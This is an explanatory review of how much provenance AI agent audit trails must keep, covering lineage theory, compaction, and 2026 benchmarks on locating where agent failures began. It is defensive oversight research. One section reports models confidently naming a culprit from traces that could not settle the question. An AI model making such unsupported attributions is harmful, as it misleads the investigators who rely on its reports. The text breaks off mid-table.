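# How Much Provenance History AI Agent Audit Trails Need to Retain

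## What an agent audit trail contains and how it can be shortened

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, query databases, send messages or make payments for a person or company. It chooses its steps as it runs, so people cannot learn what it will do by reading its program beforehand. When something goes wrong, they depend on whatever record was stored of the agent's actions and their context. This record is called the audit trail.

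Provenance is information about where an output or action came from: its inputs, the steps between, and who or what carried them out. Full lineage keeps every recorded input and decision and every link from an action back to its original sources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leans towards full lineage, recommending that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. But such records take up space and hold a lot of personal data, and many designs keep less. Truncated provenance omits older records, distant links or whole fields, while summarised provenance replaces the original records with a shorter account. How much an organisation can discard depends on what people will later need to find out.

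### The record of one run

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) starts with an office agent that looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for an employee. A day later the recipient complains that the email disclosed information that should have stayed private. Suppose the run had six steps. A manager asked the agent to write to a customer about a late refund, the agent retrieved the customer's file, the model drafted a reply and then requested a call to the mail tool, a supervisor approved the call, and the mail server delivered the message. Each step is an event, and the ordered events make up the trace of the run.

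| Step | Metadata it can leave | Payload it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| User request | Time, user account, conversation identifier | The text of the request |
| Retrieved document | Time, identifier of the data source | The search query and the passages returned |
| Model call | Model name, token counts, reason the model stopped | Instructions and messages sent to the model, and its reply |
| Tool call | Tool name, time, error code if the call failed | Recipient, subject, body, and the tool's response |
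| Approval | Approver, time, verdict, version of the rule applied | The draft that the approver saw |
| Outcome | Delivery status, message identifier | The email as the customer received it |

Metadata describes an event, and payload is its content. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, describes the same split between fields with a fixed structure, such as model identifiers, and questions, retrieved text and model messages, which are mostly free text. Metadata is small and easy to search, while payload is bulky and contains the customer's name and complaint.

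Common practice already favours metadata. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard from an open-source project for monitoring software, requires two fields for every model call, the operation name and the model provider. It recommends others, such as token counts. The messages going into and out of the model are opt-in, and carry a warning that they are likely to contain personal data. A developer who keeps the defaults therefore gets a shortened record without having chosen to shorten it. A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, gives standard names to steps such as retrieving a document or executing a tool. None of its eight named operations is an approval, though developers may add their own names. Wang and colleagues likewise found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while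 fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under.

### Events and the links between them

An event log lists an agent's steps in order. It can show that the agent retrieved a customer's file at 10:02 and sent an email at 10:05, but not that the email's text came from that file, because the agent may have opened a second file at 10:03. An investigator needs a link from the email back to its source to establish that. Nian and colleagues point out that an ordinary trace records what each step did and leaves people to infer what that step relied on.

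The usual vocabulary for such links is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Formal lineage is built from chains of PROV relations such as "used" (a step read this item) and "wasGeneratedBy" (this item came out of that step). *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly recommends "causal decision paths", which would connect an action to the prompts, retrieved material, tool calls, policy decisions and delegations behind it.

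Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, tested whether investigators could infer the links between sessions from timing, using 45 real sessions of a coding agent recorded on one developer's workstation between April and October 2026. They found 24 pairs of sessions in which one read a file that the other had written. A rule that linked two sessions if the second began within ten minutes of the first ending flagged 7 pairs. Six of these were correct, but the rule missed the other 18. The typical gap between writing a file and reading it in another session was 8.8 days. The data come from one person's work, and the prototype matched files by path without comparing their contents, so some links may be weaker than they appear. Still, the rule missed so many links that timing is a poor substitute for recording them.

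### What an auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events and reaching a verdict. Shortening a record affects auditability, and the damage is hard to undo because auditing cannot restore a field that nobody kept.

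They divide auditability into five dimensions, each matching one part of the verdict an auditor must deliver:

- Action recoverability: what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- Lifecycle coverage: the context of the action, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs.
- Policy checkability: whether an auditor can decide from the record that the agent kept or broke a rule.
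- Responsibility attribution: the chain of users, agents, tools and services that led to the action.
- Evidence integrity: whether the record has protection against undetected changes.

The first dimension shows that an action can be "covered" without being "recoverable". If a log records that the agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, the log would score highly on a count of logged events, but an investigator would learn almost nothing from it.

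Policy checkability rests on a short formal result. Applying a machine-checkable rule π, such as "this tool requires prior user approval", to a record L gives an answer π(L) of "comply", "violate" or ⊥, meaning undecidable from the record. If the rule needs a certain field, and that field is missing from every step that could have supplied it, then π(L) = ⊥, however many other events the record contains. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it means that a record's size is a poor guide to its usefulness. An auditor with a gigabyte of records that lack the approval field cannot determine from them whether anyone approved the email.

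The result covers only mechanical rules. It does not cover a rule such as "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer", which is close to the one at stake in the refund case. Someone probably has to read the email to judge such a rule, so the payload is worth keeping after all. The whole framework has also not yet been shown working together. The paper tests the framework's parts separately, with tools its authors built, and gives no thresholds for how much evidence is enough.

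### Four ways to shorten the record

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight things a reviewer may need to reconstruct: why the agent acted; which source, model, memory, permission and tool it used; who approved the action; and what changed. Four broader questions are enough for comparing ways to shorten a record: what happened, why, on whose authority, and whether anyone can trust the record.

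The crudest method is to delete everything older than a fixed retention period. This removes the evidence for all four questions about the deleted events. "Why" is likely to become harder to answer first, because investigations tend to start with a recent harm and work back to the origin step, the one that introduced the failure. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar studied, half of the links between sessions spanned 8.8 days or more, so a seven-day retention period would have deleted the earlier end of those links before the later session opened the file. Deletion can also make the remaining records harder to trust, because many audit ledgers chain their entries together with hashes (short fingerprints that change if the content changes), and removing an entry breaks the chain unless the designers planned for it.

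Dropping fields keeps every event but records less about each one. Without the tool's arguments, an investigator may be unable to establish what happened, and without the approver's identity, on whose authority it happened. Some of this information can be preserved by reducing fields instead of dropping them entirely. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system that sorts every field of an action into one of three tiers. The ledger stores harmless fields that a rule may need, such as the number of attachments, unchanged. It stores identifying fields in a less revealing form. For example, it keeps only the domain of a recipient's address, which is enough to check a rule against emailing outside the company. An email's subject and body never leave the customer's own system. The ledger also stores a hash of the complete, unreduced parameters. An investigator who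 obtains a copy of the email from elsewhere can confirm that it matches the entry if they can rebuild every parameter exactly, but without a copy they learn nothing about what the email said.

The third method removes redundant events. It is hard to decide which events are redundant before knowing what an investigation will be about. In Nian and colleagues' version of the email run, a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, the agent retried with altered wording, and a human approved the second attempt. A thinning rule that keeps only the successful attempt would leave a query, an approval and an email. An auditor could still see roughly what happened, but could not tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy. That difference matters for judging both why the agent acted and what the approval was worth.

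A summary can record the main points of a long run in a few lines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a handoff record in which one field is kept through two rounds of summarising and lets a reviewer answer "why" without reading three agents' transcripts. But a summary is harder to trust than the original records because it is new text, often written by a language model, and nobody can check it against the originals once they are gone. Any details its author left out as unimportant are then lost as well.

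Keeping an agent's entire log is not enough to make it trustworthy, because the log may omit events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the agent's log contains three emails, while the mail gateway, run by a different team, recorded four. An investigator could not discover the fourth email from the agent's log alone, however long it was kept.

### Working history and stored history

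Much of what developers write about shortening agent histories is about fitting them into a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at each call, rather than about the audit trail. Long tasks overflow this window, so developers trim old tool results or use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the agent's working history with a summary so that the run can continue. These methods change the text the model works from, but they need not change what investigators can read afterwards.

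Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service built on that separation. An append-only log, called the session, records the run's events outside the context window. The software that runs the model can fetch any part of the log and reshape it before passing it to the model, without changing the log. The article also cautions that messages removed by compaction can be recovered only if they were stored.

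*Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) describes a similar distinction in Google's Agent Development Kit between the working context, which the software rebuilds for each call and then discards, and the session, a durable log of messages, tool calls, results and errors. But the kit compacts the session itself. A model summarises older events, the software adds the summary to the log as a new event, and it may then prune the originals. If pruning is on, a measure meant to shorten the model's context also shortens the audit trail, possibly without the agreement of anyone responsible for audits.

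A complete stored history can mislead an investigator who assumes that the model had all of it in its context. If compaction dropped the supervisor's instruction at step 40, the model was working without it at step 90, even though the log still contains it. To explain the agent's behaviour, an investigator needs both the original events and the summary that the model received.

### How much to keep: two positions

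In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping records across a system's whole life. They want developers to document at the design stage how components depend on each other, engineers to record each step of execution, deployers to write down who is responsible for what, and someone to track effects on users over many interactions. Their main reason is that harm often comes from a combination of parts that each passed their own safety review. Some harms also build up over weeks or months without any single interaction looking wrong.

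They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

κ = Pr[harm | the run as it happened] − Pr[harm | the same run with that party's decisions neutralised].

No log contains the second term, since that run never took place. Investigators would have to estimate it from traces, replays and controlled tests, which is why Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor. In their preliminary experiments on four benchmarks, monitors that read only the opening part of a run did much better than chance at predicting which runs would fail. This is evidence that traces contain early warning signs, but the experiments did not measure κ or compare long records with short ones. Hu and colleagues answer the objection that all this record-keeping is a burden by arguing that lack of trust limits the use of agents more than lack of capability does, and that provenance builds trust. They may be right about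 adoption, but their argument does not show which records build trust and which only add to the burden.

The opposing position is that a permanent record should hold little besides decisions. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a layer that authorises agents' actions, says that its "log contains only decision records." Such a record is complete if someone without access to the agent's reasoning can rerun the authorisation on the same inputs, reach the same answer, and verify that nobody has tampered with the record. For the refund email, it would show whether the company's policy allowed the message, but a different record would be needed to explain how another customer's details got into the draft.

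Privacy is the stronger argument for this view. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log, which includes retrieved personal data and intermediate reasoning, becomes a high-value target for attackers. Khan and Kumar found strings resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records from 16 of their 45 sessions. Their own ledger, which stores no content, contained none. Oswal adds that the features that make a ledger trustworthy also make its entries hard to erase, so a careless entry stays for years.

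Storage cost seems a weaker reason to shorten a trail, at least for text. The same ledger reduced 76.1 MB of transcripts to 15.2 MB, but the original 76.1 MB covered more than five months of one developer's work and was already easy to store. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) also reports that reconstructing a history exactly does not necessarily require keeping megabytes of data. A company running thousands of agents would face higher storage costs.

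The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because neither has to put everything in one place. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, says the permanent audit record of a data export should include the number of rows and the policy settings, but never the exported data. It also allows more detailed operational logs in a separate store with different access controls. The two camps would then still have to settle who may read the second store and how long to keep it. Nian and colleagues favour selective recording, redaction and hashed summaries over giving up on audits, but admit that they have not established which of these methods keep a record good enough for an audit.

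## Tracing an action through its full lineage

Judging what a shortened record loses requires knowing what a complete record lets an investigator do. Database researchers have worked for more than 25 years on a simpler tracing problem, which is to find the stored rows that produced a given row in a query result. Their exact definitions show that a list of sources leaves out facts an investigator may need.

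### Lineage as a set of sources

*Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses* (Cui and Widom, 2000) describes a user who monitors a list of "promising" industries, which a database computes from tables of share prices, company earnings and past share purchases. An industry qualifies if one of its stocks costs more than the average price buyers paid for it and less than 40 times its earnings per share. The user asks which data put "computer" on the list. The tracing procedure returns four rows: the latest price of a stock called BBB, its earnings, and two purchases of it. It omits rows about CCC, another computer stock, because they did not contribute to the result.

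The formal definition starts from an operation Op that turns input tables T₁, …, Tₘ into an output containing a row t. The lineage of t consists of the largest subsets T₁\*, …, Tₘ\* of those tables for which

(a) Op(T₁\*, …, Tₘ\*) = {t}, and

(b) for every row t\* in any Tᵢ\*, Op(T₁\*, …, {t\*}, …, Tₘ\*) ≠ ∅.

Condition (a) requires the chosen rows to produce t and nothing else. Condition (b) excludes rows that contribute nothing by requiring that the operation still produce something when any one chosen row replaces all the rows chosen from its table. Taking the largest such subsets ensures that no contributing row is missing. For a query with several operations, the procedure applies the definition to each in turn, working back from the result to the original tables.

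Suppose a company's refund system holds a customer record c, a policy p that grants refunds for late deliveries, and a memory note m. An agent saved the note in an earlier session, stating that a manager promised this customer a refund. The system approves a refund if it finds the customer's record and at least one ground for paying. It pairs the record with each ground, giving two intermediate rows, (c, p) and (c, m), and then merges them into one approved refund. Tracing the refund backwards leads to both intermediate rows, and then to the sources of each row. The plain lineage is the union of these sources, {c, p, m}.

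Tracing also needs the original data, which may have changed or become unreachable by the time someone runs the trace. Cui and Widom therefore considered storing copies of source tables or intermediate results next to the result. Similarly, a link to record c in an agent's audit trail is of limited use if someone has since edited c and nobody kept the version the agent read.

### Alternatives and joint use

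The set {c, p, m} does not show whether the refund needed all three sources or only some of them. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced a more informative record called why-provenance, which describes the source data that influenced whether a result exists. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains it through witnesses, where a witness is a set of input records that is enough to guarantee the result. The number of possible witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database, so why-provenance keeps only those that follow from the structure of the query. The refund has two such witnesses, so its why-provenance is {{c, p}, {c, m}}.

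Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, went further and recorded provenance as a polynomial. Each source gets a variable. If an operation combines two rows, it multiplies their labels, and if it merges alternative routes to the same row, it adds them. Pairing the customer record with each ground gives c·p and c·m, and merging the two rows gives

c·p + c·m.

The simpler records can be derived from this one. Listing the sources in each term gives {{c, p}, {c, m}}, and pooling all the terms gives the plain lineage, {c, p, m}. The plain lineage isn't enough to recover the polynomial, because a refund that required the record, the policy and the note together would have the same lineage but a different polynomial, c·p·m.

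The difference matters if the manager later denies making a promise. To test whether the refund is still justified, an investigator sets m to 0 and the sources that are still valid to 1. The first polynomial becomes 1·1 + 1·0 = 1, so the policy alone justifies the refund. The second becomes 1·1·0 = 0, so the company paid money it did not owe. An investigator who has only the set {c, p, m} cannot tell these cases apart.

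Why-provenance would have been enough here, since striking out {c, m} leaves {c, p}. The polynomial adds how many times the query used each source. In an example from Green and colleagues, one result has the polynomial 2r² + rs, meaning that the query reached it in three ways, two of which used row r twice while the third used r and s together. (They apply the name "why-provenance" to the flat set of sources, so the term does not mean the same thing in every paper.)

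Green and colleagues proved that substituting values into a stored polynomial gives the same answer as rerunning the query with those values attached to the inputs. The values can represent whether someone trusts a source or how many copies of it exist. This suits audits because nobody has to know at the time of recording which source will later come under suspicion. But the proof only covers queries that select, project, join and merge rows, with no subtraction, so it doesn't cover a rule with an exception, such as "refund unless the account is under investigation".

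Cheney and colleagues also show that two queries that always return identical results can still produce different witnesses, because one query reads a row it did not need. Only the minimal witnesses, those from which nothing can be removed, are certain to be the same. A company that compares provenance from two versions of its refund software could therefore see differences that don't affect whether the refund was right.

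### Where a value came from

Where-provenance identifies where a query copied a value from. If the refund system copied the customer's account number from c, the where-provenance of that number is the account field of c. The refund may also have depended on the policy, but the policy does not appear in the where-provenance because the system copied no part of the payment instruction from it. An investigator would use why-provenance to decide whether the company owed the refund, and where-provenance to find out why the money went to the wrong account.

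| Form | Record for the refund | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lineage | {c, p, m} | Which sources contributed |
| Why-provenance | {{c, p}, {c, m}} | Which combinations were each enough |
| Polynomial | c·p + c·m | The same, and how often each source was used |
| Where-provenance | Account number: account field of c | Which field supplied a copied value |

Searching for matching text afterwards is much less reliable than recording the copy when it happens. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a travel database in which an agency's name appears in two tables. A query can take the name from either table and return the same answer, but the where-provenance differs. Likewise, if the note m also contained the account number, a search would find it in both c and m, and only a record made during the run would show which one the system had used.

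### From database rows to agent steps

An agent's run mixes database queries with model calls, tool calls and human decisions, so its lineage needs a broader vocabulary. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the PROV standard's data model, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the refund run, the customer record, the prompt and the payment request are entities, while model calls and tool calls are activities. An agent is any person, organisation or software that bears responsibility for an activity. Besides "used" and "wasGeneratedBy", the model includes "wasDerivedFrom", which links an entity to another it was based on, and "actedOnBehalfOf", which records delegation. The delegating party keeps some responsibility for the outcome, so this relation can connect an AI agent's payment to the employee who started the run.

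*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents in scientific workflows. It records each call to a language model with its prompt, the model used, settings such as temperature, and the response. If a tool consulted the model, a "wasInformedBy" link connects the tool's execution to that call. The same graph also records the ordinary computing tasks around these steps. Developers mark each tool with a single line of code and wrap the model in a recording layer, and the software captures inputs and outputs as the workflow runs.

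They demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D-printing system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings, and a scoring routine rates them. An agent then prompts GPT-4o, a language model, to choose a setting. Each decision is an input to the next, so one error can spread through the rest of a print, which may have thousands of layers.

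With the graph, an engineer can trace a bad decision back to the tool execution that produced it, then to the scores, the physics model's output and the previous layer's decision, and eventually to the sensor data and the original setup. The engineer can also trace it forward through every later decision that used it. Souza and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary. They showed that the graph supports such queries, but did not measure how often a trace finds the true cause of an error.

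### Backward and forward traces

Security analysts have long traced events both backward and forward to investigate break-ins. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen et al., 2020) describes a backward trace as a search for everything that could have affected a suspicious item, and a forward trace as a search for everything that depends on it. In both, one event can lead to another only if it happened earlier and the later event worked with its output.

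For the refund, a backward trace might run as follows:

1. The payment came from a call to the payments tool.
2. A model call generated the arguments of that tool call.
3. The model call used a prompt containing c, p and m.
4. An agent had written m in a session nine days earlier.
5. In that session, the agent had read an email in which the customer claimed that a manager had promised a refund.

Now that the investigator knows where the false statement entered the system, they run a forward trace from m to find what else it affected. Suppose the trace finds two more payments to the same customer. One is a shipping credit with the polynomial c·q + c·m, where q is another policy, and the other is a goodwill payment with the polynomial c·m. Setting m to 0 leaves support for the credit but none for the goodwill payment. Plain lineage would link both payments to the false note, so staff would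 have to review each from scratch.

A single missing record can stop this process. If the company had deleted the earlier session, the backward trace would end at step 3 with a note of unknown origin. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on investigating cyberattacks, describes the same weakness in security tools that follow links through a graph, where a missing entity or relationship stalls the investigation.

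*TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes a database for agents' traces that would support lineage queries beyond these two. One query would reconstruct the context a model had before compaction and identify which compaction removed an instruction that the agent later violated. Others concern the judgements that people or models make about a trace, such as "this step caused the failure". The database would store each judgement with the evidence behind it, the model that made it and the criterion it applied, so that if any of these changed, users could find the judgements that need another look. Links labelled "supported by" or "inconsistent with" would let evidence against a conclusion stay attached to it, which could be valuable in audits where a language model reads the traces. The system is still only a proposal, and many design questions remain open, including how to combine fast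 graph searches with the storage of large amounts of text.

### Context and influence

Database lineage is exact because the rule that turned inputs into outputs is known. A database can label a row c·p with certainty because its own code combined c with p. No comparable rule exists for a language model that reads a record, a policy and a note and then decides to pay. The methods in Cui and Widom's *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations* (2003) use whatever is known about a step's structure. They still work when nothing is known, but then the only safe assumption is that the output may depend on all of the input. *Supporting fine-grained database lineage tracking*, a dissertation from Purdue University, calls tracing through a black-box function "inherently difficult" and instruments the program's code instead. This helps with ordinary software but would help much less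 with a language model, because nearly every word of the prompt enters into the computation of the reply.

W3C concludes that a chain of "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" links in PROV is necessary for derivation but does not prove it. For example, an artist may mix some paint while working on a picture and never apply it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the picture, but people would not normally say that the picture derives from that paint. W3C leaves open how to establish that a derivation took place.

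An agent's log has the same limit. It can show that the note m was in the model's context, but not that the note influenced the decision. The model may have relied on the policy and ignored the note, or the reverse. Any explanation the model gave is also evidence, but the stated reason may differ from what determined the reply. The polynomial c·p + c·m therefore has a clear meaning only where ordinary code applies the refund rule and records which grounds it found. If the model decides freely, nobody can tell from the log where the plus and multiplication signs belong.

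Values passed between tools are easier to trace. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) defines a graph in which each argument of a tool call links to the earlier tool call or user prompt that supplied it, much like where-provenance. The account number in the refund would link to the call that retrieved c. If a value's stated source does not match anything in the run, the system labels it unknown and treats it as hostile.

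A complete record of the context can also rule out sources. If neither m nor anything written with its help was in the prompt, m did not influence that call. The exact prompt is therefore worth recording, even though it does not show which of its contents mattered.

Investigators could narrow things further with experiments that apply the causal measure κ from Hu and colleagues to a single input instead of a responsible party. But comparing decisions with and without one input can mislead, as the refund shows. If investigators remove m and run the decision again, the policy still justifies the refund. If they restore m and remove p, the note still justifies it. Each source appears to have made no difference, although removing both would have stopped the payment. Investigators would therefore have to test combinations of inputs, of which there are 2ⁿ for n inputs. Where the refund rule is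 explicit, they can use its witnesses to choose which sources to remove together. For a free decision by a model, they would have to guess which combinations to try and repeat each test because the model's replies can vary.

### When everything depends on everything

An investigator who cannot separate influence from presence has to treat everything in the context as a possible cause. In a long run this soon becomes useless. Agents commonly send the model the whole conversation so far with every request, and *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable as long as the model itself decides what to do next, since it must work out from the history where it is in the task. Step 2 then depends on step 1, step 3 on steps 1 and 2, and so on. For 1,000 steps, the number of links is

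0 + 1 + 2 + … + 999 = (1,000 × 999) / 2 = 499,500.

A computer can easily store half a million links, but they do not narrow a trace. Tracing backward from the last step or forward from the first returns all 999 other steps. Compaction reduces the number of links but hardly helps the investigator. If a summary replaces the first 500 steps, step 501 links only to the summary, but the summary links to all 500.

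Security researchers call this dependence explosion, or dependency explosion. In *MPI*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2017) trace it to how analysts read system logs. Analysts assume that whatever a program writes depends on everything it had already read. This assumption will not miss a real cause inside the program, but it produces a great many false ones when the program stays open all day.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) gives a realistic example. A user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes, keeping the same browser and mail program open throughout. One email linked to a malicious page, from which the browser downloaded a program that opened a back door into the computer. An administrator who traced that program backwards through the standard system log would get a graph with 354 links. The trace would lead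 to the browser, but the browser had received data through more than 200 connections, any of which could have been the source. Timing would not help either, because the connection closest to the file's creation was a harmless one to Google.

### Splitting a run into smaller units

Their remedy, BEEP, divides a program's execution into units that each handle one input, such as an email or a web request. All 94 long-running applications they examined were built around loops that process incoming events, so one pass through a loop makes a natural unit. BEEP records where each unit begins and ends, and where one unit passes work to another through the computer's memory. In the browser example, the graph shrank from 354 links to 23 and still led to the malicious email. Across three simulated attacks, the graphs were on average 41 times smaller than those from a standard audit system. Programs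 ran less than 1.4% slower, and the extra storage averaged about 12%.

Where the segment boundaries fall affects whether a trace can reach an action's cause. Lee and colleagues compared BEEP with an earlier method that starts a new segment each time a program reads from the network. The earlier method reduced the graph to 145 links, but it also removed the path to the malicious email, so no backward trace could have reached the cause. Li and colleagues describe taint analysis, a more accurate alternative that marks data and follows it through a program's internal operations. The fine-grained techniques in their survey have overheads of 2 to 10 times, and taint analysis has no simple equivalent for a model that rewrites what it reads.

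An agent's work can be divided in a similar way. Suppose the 1,000 steps cover 50 customers' cases, each taking 20 steps, and the agent starts every case with an empty context. Each case has at most (20 × 19) / 2 = 190 internal links, so the whole run has at most 9,500 instead of 499,500. A backward trace within one case returns at most 19 earlier steps, which a person can read. This works only if the model starts each case with an empty context. Dividing the log afterwards would not help if all 50 cases had been in its context together.

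*LLM-as-Code* proposes a design that would create such boundaries by default. Ordinary code runs the loop and calls the model only for particular jobs, such as summarising a document, so each call can receive a narrower context. The design is mainly meant to stop long histories from degrading the model's work, but it would also help investigators, because fewer sources could have influenced each call.

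Other designs keep one long run and choose which earlier steps the model sees. *ContextWeaver* (2026) links each step to the earlier steps it relies on and gives the model short summaries of those paths. In tests on software tasks, agents using it solved more problems than agents that kept the full history. This suggests that much of the history is unnecessary for the work, though it does not show that the chosen links match what influenced the model. *ContextRender* (2026) keeps a persistent graph of cases where it detected an agent reusing an earlier tool result, and uses the graph to decide which results to show again. This detection probably works best for values that reappear in a recognisable form, such as an account number. The influence of a note that made the agent more lenient but was never quoted would be much harder to detect.

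Memory is the hardest part to divide cleanly because it exists to carry information from one unit to another. If one session writes a false note to memory and another reads it, the backward trace stops at the note unless the log links the two sessions.

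## Which records let investigators find where a failure began

Investigators can trace a failure back to the step where it began only if the records along the way are kept in enough detail. In 2026, several groups tested which details matter by taking failed runs whose causes they already knew, hiding part of each record, and checking whether a language model could still find the step that went wrong.

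### The same run with less evidence

Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 traces of simple office workflows for *TelemetrySuffBench*, 216 with a planted fault and 96 without. In each workflow, a chain of components has to update one ticket, document or order and then check the result. The fault is always a wrong reference. Suppose the task concerns a customer's current order, but a memory lookup at step 3 picks the label "previous order". The label is valid, so the workflow continues. At step 9 another component looks the label up, opens the wrong order and updates it without raising an error, and at step 11 a final check finds the mismatch. Step 3 is the origin step, but nothing looks wrong until step 9.

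Five language models received every trace in six versions, called views. They had to determine whether the run had failed and, if so, which step introduced the fault. The detection column gives F1 scores, which fall when a model misses failures or raises false alarms.

| View | What it keeps | Detection (F1) | Origin step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answer | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
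| Content-redacted | Event types, statuses and links, with all content blanked | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Metadata | Event types, statuses, links, tool names and tool arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structural | Event order, types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| OpenTelemetry-compatible and OpenInference-compatible (two views) | Generic identity, tool, observation, status and link fields | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |

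With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the origin step in 97.2% of the faulty runs, while Qwen 3.7 Max found it in 33.8%. With the metadata view, every model still recognised nearly all the failures, but 97.9% of the answers named the mistaken update as the origin instead of the choice that led to it. A company that tests its logs only for whether they reveal failures would therefore approve a record that is almost useless for explaining them. The metadata view included the arguments of each tool call, so a log can keep some of the payload and still omit the part investigators need.

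### The fields that mattered

Zhu and Pu then sorted the fields into seven groups and hid one group at a time in 216 of the traces. They kept the numbered list of events visible throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of dropping fields, not events.

| Group | What it holds in the order example |
|---|---|
| Identity | Which component acted, the type of event and the tool's name |
| Decision | The label that a step chose, "previous order" |
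| Provenance | The register showing which order each label stands for, and retrieved documents |
| Relations | Which step passed its work to which |
| State | Tool inputs and results, and changes to memory |
| Verifier | The order that should have changed and the one that did |
| Final status | Success or failure, and any error text |

With all seven groups, the five models found between 40.3% and 100% of the failure origins in this subset. They all scored zero without the decision group, and between 9.0% and 66.0% without the provenance group. Without the state group, which holds the tool inputs and results that take up much of an ordinary log, they scored between 81.2% and 100%, and four of the five did at least as well as with all seven groups.

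With only the identity, decision, provenance and verifier fields, models found 86.1% to 100% of the origins. The weakest model, which had found 40.3% with the full record, more than doubled its score. These four groups were enough because each supplies one step of the inference. The verifier shows that the previous order changed when the current one should have. The register shows which label leads to the previous order, the decision field shows which step chose that label, and the identity field shows what that step was and which component performed it. When Zhu and Pu removed identity from this small set, accuracy fell to between 5.6% and 61.8%. With a record of tool state, verifier results and final status, which describe only later events, accuracy was zero.

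The zero for missing decision content owes something to the design of the test. The faults come in matched pairs that differ only in which step chose the wrong label, so blanking the choices makes the two traces in a pair identical. Write g for the method of shortening, and τ₁ and τ₂ for two runs with different origins. If

g(τ₁) = g(τ₂),

then any fixed way of reading the record gives the same answer for both runs and is right about one of them at most. No such reader could have scored above 50%. The models scored zero because 98.1% of their answers named the step that looked up the label.

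Real failures do not come in matched pairs, and other fields may reveal a bad choice. Zhu and Pu repeated the test on 25 runs with a different fault, in which a component accepted evidence it should have questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of the origins with the full trace and none without decision content, but these runs were also designed to become identical once that content was removed. On 144 new faulty traces from the original generator, the small set of fields was enough to find 76.4% to 99.3% of the origins. The ranking of the fields therefore looks stable for this family of faults but remains untested for most others.

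In this experiment, "decision content" means the chosen label and its type, not the model's explanation of its choice. Developers can record it in a few bytes if they know beforehand which choices matter. But an agent that writes its own plans may state a choice only in the text of a message, and developers would then have to keep the message.

### Naming one culprit when the evidence fits two

The matched pairs also allowed Zhu and Pu to test whether a model admits that a record cannot settle the matter. They hid fields until both traces in a pair were identical, and instructed the models to answer "insufficient evidence" if the record did not single out one origin. When the remaining record was sparse, no model named a culprit. When it still contained many other fields, all five did so at least some of the time:

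| Model | Named one origin anyway | Same, when told to rule out alternatives first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

A record missing one crucial field may do more harm than one missing nearly everything, because it still looks complete enough to support an accusation. Labelling the gaps was not enough to prevent this, as the models still named culprits when each hidden field was visibly marked as redacted.

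With the instruction to rule out alternatives, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 34.0% of the cases that the evidence did settle, up from 24.3% without it. The settled and unsettled records also differed in ways other than whether they had an answer, so the models may have been responding partly to those differences. Even so, investigators should not take a language model's confident answer about a shortened trace as a sign that the trace was good enough.

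### Failures that nobody planted

Synthetic faults have one known cause and a simple path from cause to symptom. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 220 failures that arose naturally when three agent systems attempted research, web and programming tasks. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, records each component's full inputs as well as its outputs. Experts then labelled the component and step responsible for each failure.

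These labels can mark a step after the failure's origin, because Chen and colleagues label the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one component makes a mistake that a later checker was supposed to catch, they blame the checker. Even with that rule, the experts' independent judgements of the step agreed only moderately to substantially, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

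Chen and colleagues gave the traces to an AI agent that could browse them and look up details as needed. They then removed the inputs to each step and what they call metadata: the task instruction, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design.

| Record | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
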